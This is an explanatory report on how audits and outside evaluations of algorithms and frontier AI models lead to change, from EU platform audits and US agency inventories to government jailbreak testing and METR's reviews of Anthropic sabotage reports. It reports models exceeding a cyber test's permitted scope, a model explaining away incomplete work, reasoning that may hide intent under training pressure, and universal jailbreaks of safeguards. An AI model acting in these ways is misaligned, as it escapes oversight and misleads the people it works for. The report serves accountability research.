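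In July 2026, the Commission fined the marketplace AliExpress €550 million, the largest fine so far, for failing to do enough about unsafe and counterfeit goods, as Corder (2026) reports in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*. These failures breached its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, the same duties on which its first auditor had declined to give an opinion. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate. A few months earlier, the Commission had fined another marketplace, Temu, €200 million. Temu had not published any audit report by December 2025.

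In its own cases, the Commission can force changes that an auditor can only recommend. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that it can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, order it to change its practices, or accept binding commitments in place of a fine. The Commission gave AliExpress until 20 October to submit a plan for fixing the breach.

### Who has to act on a bad result

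In New York, nobody has to act on a bad audit result. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has met its obligation, so the law requires little more than symbolic compliance. A federal agency or a rejected applicant could bring a discrimination case under other laws, but someone would first have to find the audit on the employer's website.

In the EU, a platform must respond to a negative audit, but it can refuse to make the recommended changes, as X and Pornhub both did. The Commission can then compel a change, though a negative audit does not oblige it to open a case. The European system is still stronger than New York's because the audit opinion, the recommendations and the platform's written reasons for refusing all go to a regulator that can act on them. It resembles the court-supervised targets for Meta's housing ads only once the Commission has completed a case.

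### The case for imperfect early audits

Defenders of these laws argue that nobody knew how to audit such systems before the laws existed, and that the first rounds of audits create auditors, methods and a baseline. Wright and colleagues severely criticize Local Law 144 but think it may do some good by making employers pause, measure outcomes, discuss what their tools do and decide whether they need them. Holznagel makes a similar point about the European reports. Outsiders can now read that Facebook takes dealing with a complaint "without undue delay" to mean within 72 hours. A regulator can argue that this is too slow, or a researcher can test whether Facebook meets the deadline.

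This is persuasive for the more concrete European duties. Auditors have now examined most of the platforms at least twice, and a duty to explain removed content is specific enough to make the comparison meaningful. It is weaker for New York, where the city keeps no central archive and some employers replaced each old audit with the new one. Much of the baseline survives only because Gerchick and colleagues saved copies.

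Albert accepts that the audits provide some baseline, but worries that even critical ones may entrench the practice of checking paperwork. FTI's report on X might have been one of the most useful baselines, because it listed specific things X had failed to examine. When BDO audited X a year later, it gave no opinion on the related duties, so its audit cannot show whether X has examined those things since.

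## How government agencies responded to audits of their own algorithms

New York State's auditors checked how a city agency enforced a law against employers, but agencies also run algorithms of their own, for example to rank suspects or screen visa applicants. These algorithms face two kinds of scrutiny. Some governments require agencies to register or assess each system. The agency writes the entry itself, so the entry amounts to external scrutiny only if someone outside the agency checks it or acts on it. In other cases, an auditor with a right of access investigates a system and publishes a judgement.

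### The American inventories

US agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year under an executive order that Congress later made law. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found the early lists unreliable. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), 20 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five had given complete information for every use. Two had listed software that they later decided was not AI.

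The lists have since grown a lot. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts about 3,600 uses, excluding those of the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence services. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase at 105% because it starts from a lower 2024 total. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which is more than a quarter of the increase FedScoop reports, and told FedScoop that it had changed what it reported, not how much AI it used.

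Some entries contain almost no detail. The Justice Department, for example, described the output of one FBI tool only as "text" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) found that the department had recorded 66 AI uses internally but left them out of its public reporting without formal justification (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*, 2026). DHS had also documented 13 uses at least a year late (Biometric Update, *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*).

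### The April 2026 deadline

In April 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, issued a rule that was supposed to change practice as well as records. It covers "high-impact" AI, systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it for harm, train its users and give people a way to appeal. They had until April 3, 2026 to comply or stop using the system. An agency could also waive a requirement that would seriously impede a critical operation.

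FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports a wide range of responses:

| Agency | Response around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Said it had paused or ended every use that fell short, without giving a number |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to "pre-deployment" |
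| State | Retired one pilot, though a spokesperson said it had decommissioned nothing |
| Energy | Relabelled two Copilot tools as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system; had not finished the safeguards for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation | Published no update |

The deadline probably led agencies to stop using a few systems. The number is hard to determine because agencies routinely drop AI tools, and about 9% of the uses in the 2025 inventory were already retired. Agencies can also exempt a tool from the requirements by moving it back to "pre-deployment", and outsiders can't see whether staff have stopped using it. NASA's spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but NASA's own inventory listed the system's monitoring and independent review as incomplete.

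Agencies hardly used waivers, which they have little need for if they can relabel a system instead. FedScoop describes one, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Energy Department did not even class that tool as high-impact.

Agencies fairly often removed the risk label from their AI uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency said the system was not the "principal basis" for a decision. The Biden administration's rule had also covered systems that "significantly influence" outcomes, so some of these agencies may have correctly applied the new, narrower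 definition. New York's hiring law has a similar gap because it exempts software that is given no more weight than the interview.

DHS decided that ELITE, a tool that extracts people's addresses from records such as warrants, was not high-impact, and says that officers review its leads before acting. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) calls this defence a fallacy. The criticism seems right, because if an officer checks only the addresses that the software suggests, the software still determines where the officer looks.

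Information is also often missing for systems that kept the high-impact label. Brookings counted 445 high-impact uses and found that more than 85% of the deployed ones lacked some required information about safeguards. The safeguards themselves may still have been in place. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had published more detail in 2024 and might still be taking the same care without describing it.

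### Homeland Security revises its list

DHS updated its AI inventory in July 2026, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had filled in most of the safeguard sections for its high-impact uses but had removed information from some entries. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased the tool's published safeguard details. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate tool back to "pilot", though it had been in operation since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard fields too.

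ICE also retired two high-impact systems. One screened job applicants' résumés. The other, the "Hurricane Score", had rated immigrants from one to five since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending. Retiring the score may be the most consequential change in the inventory. It is unclear whether the rule contributed to that decision, because DHS did not answer FedScoop's questions before publication. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the score simply hadn't worked well.

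An inventory entry can contain all the required information without showing what an agency does in practice. In February 2026, GAO found that DHS's January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes. One entry covers Mobile Fortify, an app that ICE agents use to identify people from their faces and fingerprints. DHS answered a question about monitoring for harm to civil rights by saying it had established "sufficient monitoring protocols", but gave no results or error rate. ICE added that it does not test or evaluate the matching models itself.

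### Britain and Canada

Britain made its register of algorithms mandatory for central government departments in February 2024. Officials write the entries themselves. In January 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records, far fewer than the number of algorithms in use. The best-known British withdrawal of an algorithm came before the register existed. In August 2020, following a lawsuit, the Home Office decided to drop an algorithm that sorted visa applications.

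Before a Canadian federal department automates all or part of a decision about people, its staff must complete a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels, and publish the result. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as outside review and a human making the final decision. The questionnaire can therefore change a system's design before anyone uses it, but it also gives staff a reason to choose answers that produce a lower level. Departments had published only a few dozen assessments by late 2025, when the government's first AI register listed more than 400 systems. Many of those systems make no decisions about people, so the gap doesn't measure how many departments broke the rule. There seems to be no well-documented case of an assessment stopping a system.

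### Police prediction in Los Angeles and Chicago

Inspectors general have looked more closely at individual systems, including three police prediction programmes in Los Angeles and Chicago that have since ended. The Los Angeles police began Operation LASER in 2011 to locate gun and gang violence. It also gave people points for things such as arrests, gang affiliation and recent contact with police. Each of the city's 21 police areas listed its top 12 "chronic offenders". The second programme, PredPol, used commercial software to forecast where crimes would happen.

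In March 2019 the inspector general of the Los Angeles Police Commission, a civilian board, published a review of two data-driven police programmes, LASER and PredPol. The inspector general criticised informal and inconsistent use of the tools, according to Courthouse News, and found that police data could not show whether the programmes affected crime, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. The police scrapped LASER that year and adjusted PredPol, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD’s data-driven culture under scrutiny amid scandal over fake gang identifications* (2020). They dropped PredPol in April 2020, and the police chief cited budget pressure from the pandemic.

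The review probably hastened the end of LASER, but campaigners had already done much to bring it about. The police had abandoned the chronic offender lists in August 2018 after public criticism, according to Techdirt's *LAPD Watchdog Says Department's Data-Based Policing Is Producing Nothing But Wasted Time* (2019). The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) describes a special commission meeting on the programmes a month earlier, where the American Civil Liberties Union and the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition spoke. Public pressure may therefore have led to both the review and the shutdown.

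The evidence that Chicago's audit stopped anything is even weaker. The city's police had used $3.8 million in federal grants to build models that predicted who would shoot someone or be shot. In August 2019 they told the inspector general that they would shut the models down. The grant ran out on September 30, and the police shut the models down on November 1. The inspector general did not publish the audit's results until January 2020, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020).

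Money is an obvious explanation for why the Chicago police ended the program. KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reports that the police had said they would stop when the grant ended. The ACLU of Illinois also pointed to years of public criticism and a study that had found the models ineffective. The inspector general may have added some pressure while the review was under way, but the sequence of events can be explained without it.

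The advisory did record faults that another police force could avoid. The models relied so heavily on arrests that someone arrested for a non-violent misdemeanour got a score, while someone wounded in a shooting but never arrested did not. The police had also failed to train officers in what the scores meant. Filter's *The Lessons of Chicago’s Disastrous “Crime Prediction” Experiment* reports that one version covered 398,684 people, 16.3% of them confirmed gang members, yet a district commander who used it believed the figure was 95%.

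### The Dutch audit

The Netherlands Court of Audit chose nine algorithms from across the government and judged them against the same basic requirements. In May 2022 it reported that six of them, including the police's crime prediction system, failed at least one requirement. The faults included weak control over how well an algorithm worked, a risk of bias and poor protection against unauthorised access.

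The government opened a public register of algorithms that December. The audit may have helped, but parliament had already been pressing for a register after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The scandal brought down the cabinet in January 2021.

In October 2024 the Court of Audit published a broader follow-up, a survey in which 70 government organisations reported 433 AI systems. Only 5% of these were in the public register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half. The survey did not retest the original nine, so it cannot show whether the six agencies fixed their faults. It does suggest that government organisations had not widely applied the lessons of the earlier audit.

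### What a closed recommendation measures

Audit offices often measure their influence by the share of recommendations that agencies implement. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) gives an implementation rate of 77% across the government for recommendations made five years earlier, and 86% for DHS. These high rates can include cases where an agency only wrote a document as well as cases where it changed a system.

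GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that one of the two cybersecurity tools in DHS's AI inventory was not AI. The other was meant to prevent needless sharing of personal information, but DHS had not assessed whether the data behind it was reliable. GAO made eight recommendations and had closed all of them as implemented by January 2025. For six of them, the evidence was guidance, a procedure, a plan or a description of the system. GAO closed the other two on evidence closer to practice, namely performance figures that analysts monitor monthly and a report assessing the tool's accuracy.

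GAO had reason to accept documents as evidence, because several of the recommendations had asked for them. It also rejects evidence that falls short. In 2024, DHS and Veterans Affairs each submitted a newer AI inventory to show they had fixed the gaps GAO found in 2023, but GAO kept both recommendations open because gaps remained. However, GAO doesn't mention testing the tool itself in its notes on the eight recommendations it closed.

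A closure rate also gives every recommendation the same weight. If an auditor tells an agency to write eight procedures and withdraw two faulty systems, the agency can write the procedures, keep the systems and score 80%. Paul (2026) finds in *Understanding Why Federal Oversight Recommendations Stay Open* that clear recommendations are easier to close and that structurally difficult problems take years. An auditor who wanted a better rate would therefore have some reason to recommend more procedures.

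The rate can also understate change, since auditors generally give credit only for full implementation. GAO kept one recommendation to OMB open in 2024 because OMB had issued most of the required guidance but not a template. The action that led auditors to close a recommendation can also be reversed later. In July 2024 GAO closed another recommendation because President Biden's executive order on AI had addressed it, but President Trump revoked that order after returning to office in January 2025.

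### Whether agencies are easier to move than companies

An agency has less freedom than a company to ignore an auditor. US law requires federal agencies to tell Congress in writing what they have done about GAO's recommendations, whereas an AI company doesn't have to reply to most outside testers. Citizens can also demand an agency's records, as the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition did when it sued the Los Angeles police in 2018. Elected politicians can hold hearings or attach conditions to an agency's funding. Paul considers this a strong motivator, but adds that Congress now engages less with oversight than it used to.

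These duties depend on someone enforcing them. GAO spent 18 months auditing how the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had handled agencies' data. Bracken (2026) reports in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* that four agencies gave GAO incomplete information and two did not engage at all. GAO could not determine whether the public's data had been safe.

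Political control can also loosen the rules. In October 2026, DHS adopted a policy that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including the list of prohibited uses, according to Wilkinson's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). That same month, in another report titled *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the Defense Department to carry out GAO's earlier AI recommendations.

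## What AI companies did about outside test findings

GAO can count how many of its recommendations agencies carried out. For AI companies, the closest equivalent is a Belfer Center study that Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler published in November 2026. They searched the public record for responses to outside findings about frontier models.

### How 1,120 findings became 154

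Casper and colleagues began with 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers kept only adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and pointed to a credible safety hazard. They judged hazards by the developers' own safety frameworks, so companies can't easily object that outsiders invented the standard. But a harm that the frameworks overlooked would not count, however serious.

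This left 211 findings, about one in five. Of those, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

A system card that only thanks the tester and says the company takes the result seriously would not count as a response. Neither would a new filter that solves the problem, if the company announced it without crediting the finding.

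Governments did little with the findings either. The researchers found some policy uptake for 40 of the 211, but binding action in only one case. A company could therefore be fairly confident that no government would force it to act on a finding.

Casper and colleagues claim that there is "limited public evidence" of companies consistently responding in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify. The headline figure does not mean that companies ignore 86% of serious findings. They recommend formal duties to respond and follow up, modelled on those in other regulated industries.

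### Which way the errors push

The study can only count findings and responses that somebody made public. That distorts the response rate in both directions.

| What happened | Effect on the apparent response rate |
|---|---|
| The company fixed the problem without announcing it | Too low |
| The company announced the fix but did not credit the finding | Too low |
| The company fixed the problem after the study's search ended | Too low |
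| A tester reported the problem privately and the company fixed it before release | Too low, because the success never enters the count |
| A tester reported the problem privately and the company ignored it | Too high, because the failure never enters the count |
| The company announced a fix that does not work | Too high |
| The fix worked, but the company's next model has the same problem | Too high |

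Silent fixes could change the result most, because 154 findings have no documented response and only 25 have one. If companies silently fixed one in ten of the 154 problems, the share with a real response would rise from 14% to about 22%. The share would reach half only if companies had silently fixed 65 of the 154, or 42% of them. If five of the 25 documented responses achieved nothing, the share would fall to 11%.

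Even a company with nothing to hide probably fixes some faults without reporting it. Retraining changes much of a model's behaviour at once, and the staff who do it may not know that an academic paper described one of the faults they removed. A company may also replace the faulty model. The share of published findings that led to some change is therefore probably above 14%, perhaps well above, but the public evidence isn't enough to tell whether it is 20% or 60%.

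Counting an ineffective fix as a real change matters more for safety than the opposite error, because it can leave people thinking that the problem has gone away. OpenAI's response to the GPT-5.5 jailbreak seems to meet the Belfer definition, although the UK AI Security Institute could not verify the fix. Volkswagen's first recall might have met a similar definition.

Companies also sometimes respond by promising to change their procedures. On August 3, 2026, the UK institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had in some cases gone beyond the permitted scope of a cyber test that began on July 25. OpenAI promised, among other things, clearer procedures for reporting and escalating such incidents. Those procedures could make future tests safer, but they would not by themselves make a model more likely to stay within its limits.

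Other research based on public documents has the same weakness. *Unmitigated?* (2026) examines how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, and its authors say it probably underestimates what companies do. They also warn that a company can acknowledge a risk without having done anything effective about it, and they suggest asking companies directly or looking at incident reports and enforcement actions. For the 154 findings, repeating the original test would be better than asking, at least where the model is still available, because a company that ignored a finding has an obvious reason to describe it as fixed.

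### Repairs after government testing

The best evidence that companies act on findings comes from their work with two government bodies, the UK institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of this work on September 12, 2025.

OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and CAISI's experts later attacked the released version. They found two security flaws that, in some circumstances, would have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

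The work with the UK institute lasted longer. From May 2025, its experts tried to defeat the safeguards against using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. Until GPT-5 came out in August, OpenAI repeatedly strengthened the safeguards and the institute attacked them again, and the two met about once a week. The institute made more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to correct how it enforced its policies, and others to retrain the software that detects dangerous requests.

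In this case, unlike with GPT-5.5, the tester could test the repairs. According to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards as a whole became substantially stronger. By the end, the institute's experts could still find a universal jailbreak, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many warnings. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, and it thinks its monitoring would probably have caught an ordinary user who tried the same thing.

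Anthropic had US CAISI and UK AISI test several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to detect and block jailbreaks. The testers found weaknesses both before and after release. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company patched some of them. After one universal jailbreak, it redesigned the structure of the safeguard, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not others like it. Anthropic reported no completed fix for the most recent jailbreak, only that it was using the result to improve its safeguards.

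Companies wrote these accounts and chose what to include. The testers support them in general terms. NIST, the US standards agency, says the two companies made concrete security improvements because of CAISI's work, though it refers readers to the companies' posts for the details. Government testers also have an interest in showing that their work gets results. Even so, the accounts are specific enough that the testers could contradict them if they were false, and a company would take a considerable risk by inventing a dozen reports from a government laboratory.

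These repairs don't refute the Belfer result. Casper and colleagues counted findings in published reports, but the institutes gave many of theirs to the companies privately, so the figures may leave out some of these repairs. The companies also made the repairs when a government team had unusually deep access and worked with their engineers for months, whereas an academic who publishes a finding about a product already on sale doesn't have weekly meetings with the company to raise it again.

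### Forty times as much effort

The UK institute has also measured whether safeguards are getting harder to defeat. It records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a figure that a company can't improve by writing a better system card.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 AI systems. Of two models released six months apart, the newer one took experts roughly 40 times as long to jailbreak for biological misuse. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

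The improvement is large, but it started from a low base. A fortyfold increase from ten minutes, for example, is still less than seven hours, about one working day for one expert. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can also reuse it or share it, so the hours of work protect the model only until the first success. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

The figure also compares just two models on one kind of misuse. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK institute said that companies had concentrated on protecting against a subset of dangerous requests, and that other requests still got past the safeguards much more easily. A model can therefore look robust in its system card while users post its toxic answers online within days. Davies also said that the institute took about 30 minutes to jailbreak the latest models from some developers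 and about five hours to jailbreak those from others.

Experts took six hours to break GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in April 2026. That test didn't cover biological misuse, so it doesn't show whether the improvement in biology safeguards has continued. Expert hours may also become a less useful measure, because in February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

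### How much credit outside testing deserves

The case for crediting outside testers with particular repairs is strong. OpenAI fixed two flaws a day after CAISI reported them. Anthropic says one finding made it redesign its safeguard. Other people might have found the same problems eventually, but perhaps only after an attacker had.

The general improvement in safeguards is harder to attribute to the UK institute. Davies credits "dedicated investment from companies" for why some types of request are better protected than others. OpenAI's biological safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns, and Anthropic pays members of the public to report weaknesses. These efforts would have strengthened the safeguards even without the UK institute.

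The areas where safeguards improved don't show whether outside testing caused the improvement. It is clearest for biological misuse, which government testers worked on intensively, but the companies' own safety frameworks also treated that risk as a priority. The differences between developers are a little more informative. The institute tested models with strong safeguards and models with weak ones, so being tested was evidently not enough to make a safeguard strong. Perhaps the developers with stronger safeguards worked more closely with the institute, or perhaps they spent more. The institute did not design its trends report to compare developers, so outsiders can't use it to find out.

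Selection may exaggerate the testers' influence, as with OSHA's voluntary safety programme. But the measured increase may understate how much the safeguards improved. The institute's experts have presumably become better at finding jailbreaks, and companies have given them more help. With today's skills, they might defeat the older model faster than they did before.

Outside testing and company investment also depend on each other, because engineers can't repair a weakness until someone finds it, and finding it is useless unless engineers work on it. Government testing probably deserves full credit for some specific repairs and a modest, unknown share of the overall trend. A better estimate would need something like the comparison of Meta's housing and job ads. For example, a company could let outsiders test its safeguards against one kind of misuse but not another, spend the same amount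 on both, and then have a new team try to break both sets of safeguards.

### What a short or restricted test misses

CAISI's experts first thought the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. After more analysis, they found a way past those protections, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. If they had run out of time after the first analysis, they would have reported the flaws as harmless, and OpenAI would have had little reason to hurry.

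Tests of what a model can do have the same problem. OpenAI notes in its 2026 guidance for evaluators that, in one of the UK institute's cyber tests, raising the amount of text the model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) improved its performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million. An evaluator who could afford only 10 million tokens would have reported a noticeably less dangerous model. OpenAI recommends describing such scores as lower bounds, but a hurried reader may still take them as a measure of the danger.

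The access testers get matters as much as the time they have. OpenAI gave the UK institute unreleased safeguards, versions of its models that would answer harmful requests, and the written reasoning of the software that monitors users. It also let the institute's experts switch off individual protections to test the rest. Anthropic shared its design documents and a list of known weaknesses, and showed testers how its classifiers scored each attempt. Anthropic found that this information let testers attack the most promising places "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses".

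Deep access makes results harder to interpret. OpenAI points out that some of the institute's discoveries would have been much harder for real attackers to make. A company could fairly argue that such a finding is less urgent than it looks. But access speeds up the search, and a determined attacker with more time might make the same discovery.

Most evaluators have far less access. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the term, so a developer can call almost any arrangement appropriate. Access also tends to end too early. Brundage and colleagues report that companies frequently update their systems without letting outsiders reassess the risk. Accurate test results for a March version may therefore not apply to the version customers use in June.

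The time a company allows for testing also affects the Belfer count. A company that gives testers three days will probably receive fewer adverse findings than one that gives them three months, so it will have fewer to leave unanswered. The more open company could therefore end up with more apparent failures.

### What confidentiality hides

Even after a thorough test, the public may learn very little. Under contract excerpts OpenAI has published, the tester's own results and anything an unreleased model produces count as OpenAI's confidential information. The contract's terms are also confidential. In one excerpt, the duty of secrecy mostly ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the company will usually have replaced the model.

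If a tester under such a contract found a serious weakness in an unreleased model and then discovered that OpenAI's announced fix didn't work, the tester would need OpenAI's written approval to publish that. OpenAI has let METR, Apollo Research and Irregular publish reports. It isn't publicly known to have blocked a result like this one, but a blocked result would leave no public evidence.

A company can also control how readers learn about the results it releases. The Future of Life Institute found that one developer reviewed and could redact evaluators' work before they published it, and wrote its own summary of their main findings. Brundage and colleagues add that system cards vary greatly in how they describe outside tests and often omit the methods. Without the methods, a reader can't tell whether testers who found "no major issues" spent a month attacking the model or an afternoon.

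Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a working jailbreak before the company has fixed it would help attackers, and a detailed description of the fix could help them find another. But a company can report how serious a finding was, what kind of change it made and whether the tester tried again, without revealing the attack. OpenAI and Anthropic did much of this in September 2025.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) criticises "exit clauses", which let a developer block publication of an assessment. These clauses may persuade more companies to take part, but the public may then learn only that a review took place. The paper suggests that developers publish a response to each assessment, listing the recommendations they intend to adopt, with a deadline and who is responsible for each, and then post regular progress updates. If companies did this, silent fixes would become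 much rarer and a study like the Belfer Center's would be far easier to interpret.

Companies can accept looser terms for outside evaluations when they want to. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its 2026 risk review and let it publish without their approval. This was more access and editorial freedom than in earlier outside evaluations, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The public version still left out some supporting detail without marking the omissions.

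### What the companies say the tests are for

AI companies mostly describe outside tests as a way to check their own conclusions. In its 2025 account of external testing, OpenAI says the tests confirm its safety claims or add evidence for them, protect against blind spots and make risks more transparent. The Frontier Model Forum says outside tests can build confidence in safety claims, make the methods more independent and supply expertise that a company lacks. In both accounts, company staff carry out the main assessment and outsiders supplement it.

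In these descriptions, no company commits to acting on a bad result, and staff weigh outside findings along with other evidence. OpenAI says that outside assessments have shaped its decisions about releasing models, but the examples it gives are better testing methods and additional expert opinion. It gives no example of a release that an outside result delayed or stopped.

The AI Security Institute gives its work a somewhat larger role. It wants to verify companies' claims independently and help decision-makers judge whether the safeguards are sufficient for a particular release. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the purpose of the institute's jailbreak work as informing governments about the risks and helping developers strengthen their systems. A tester who aims to help developers has reason to stay until the repair works, while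 one hired to provide evidence for a system card is finished when the card comes out.

The companies' description suits some findings better than others. A jailbreak is a defect that the company can repair. If a tester reports that a model is good at planning cyberattacks, there may be nothing to repair, because the same skill helps people defend their networks. The company might add safeguards, limit who can use the model or decide that its existing protections are enough. The last decision could be correct, but in the Belfer count it would look like a failure to respond because it produces no new mitigation.

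That is a fair objection to treating all 154 findings as neglected, but it doesn't excuse the silence. A company that decides its existing protections are enough can publish its reasons, as OpenAI did when it rejected some of the reviewers' recommendations on gpt-oss. The tester could then say whether those reasons were sound.

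## What outside reviewers changed in AI companies' risk reports and safeguards

Outsiders can test an AI model for weaknesses, or they can examine the company's argument that the model is safe. METR has examined Anthropic's risk reports since 2025 and published its objections, sometimes to two versions of the same report, so anyone can compare what METR asked for with what Anthropic changed.

The changes fall into three kinds. Anthropic can revise a report's text by correcting an error or filling a gap in an argument. It can supply evidence that METR or the public didn't have. Or it can change its practice, for example by monitoring more of what its AI agents do.

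This section covers Anthropic more than other companies because METR has published more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The closest equivalents for OpenAI are METR's recommendations on the gpt-oss tests and its assessments of single models before release, such as its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in the *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Outsiders can't use either to compare two drafts of a company's own risk report. The long list of faults found at Anthropic is therefore little evidence that its reports are worse than its competitors'.

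### An answer Anthropic had to correct

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk of sabotage as very low but not fully negligible. Sabotage here means actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low.

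METR had started in August by asking Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions. Some concerned the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers read this reasoning to catch a model planning something harmful, but if training penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave that reasoning out. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

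This changed the text, but it was valuable because Anthropic had been wrong about its own training. METR also advised the company to avoid exposing reasoning to grading pressure, and Anthropic suggested steps to reduce it in future models. Those steps were apparently not enough, since the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists such exposure among the problems that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026.

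An earlier draft of METR's review contained 6 significant and 17 minor objections, and the final version contained 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Some of those 12 were new, so more than half of the original objections no longer appeared. METR could check only some of what Anthropic told it during the review. It interviewed one employee to look for misrepresentations and noticed no substantial ones, but it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into newer models.

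### Nine objections removed in twenty days

Anthropic sent METR a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on February 11, 2026, and a revised version on March 3. METR reviewed both, and its later review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), lists nine objections that METR dropped because of the revisions. Several concern misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

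| Objection that METR dropped | Severity | What METR found lacking |
|---|---|---|
| The case that training was unlikely to create dangerous goals considered mainly reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and neglected other stages | Significant | Reasoning |
| The report did not say clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage | Significant | Reasoning |
| The report said it knew of no active attempts to hide what was happening, though the model often explained away incomplete work | Minor | Information |
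| A model might find more ways around security than the single human insider in Anthropic's comparison | Minor | Reasoning |
| The argument about misalignment spreading between copies of the model did not cover copies used outside Anthropic | Minor | Reasoning |
| That argument also merged two claims: that staff would notice a large spread, and that an unnoticed one would not be catastrophic | Minor | Reasoning |
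| The report did not explain why poisoned training data would have little effect | Minor | Reasoning |
| The report did not explain why self-spreading misalignment was unlikely | Minor | Reasoning |
| The report omitted the model's low score on a test of rare, deliberate failures | Already settled privately | Information |

Anthropic could answer all nine by writing a better report or disclosing more. Opus 4.6 was already on sale and did not change between February and March, yet METR's rating improved for one main claim, that Anthropic's training was unlikely to give a model dangerous goals. In February, METR found significant issues with the reasoning and "mostly" agreed with the claim. In March, it rated the reasoning sufficient and agreed outright.

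METR had a legitimate reason to change the rating, because a better argument can make a true claim more believable. But the new rating does not mean that Anthropic made the model safer. In one case METR dropped an objection while the behaviour that prompted it continued. Its March review still lists explaining away incomplete work as an example of misaligned behaviour by Opus 4.6.

METR published both reviews and referred readers to the February one because it covers the report as METR originally received it. If METR had published only the later review, without its list of dropped objections, outsiders could not have known how much weaker the report's first version was.

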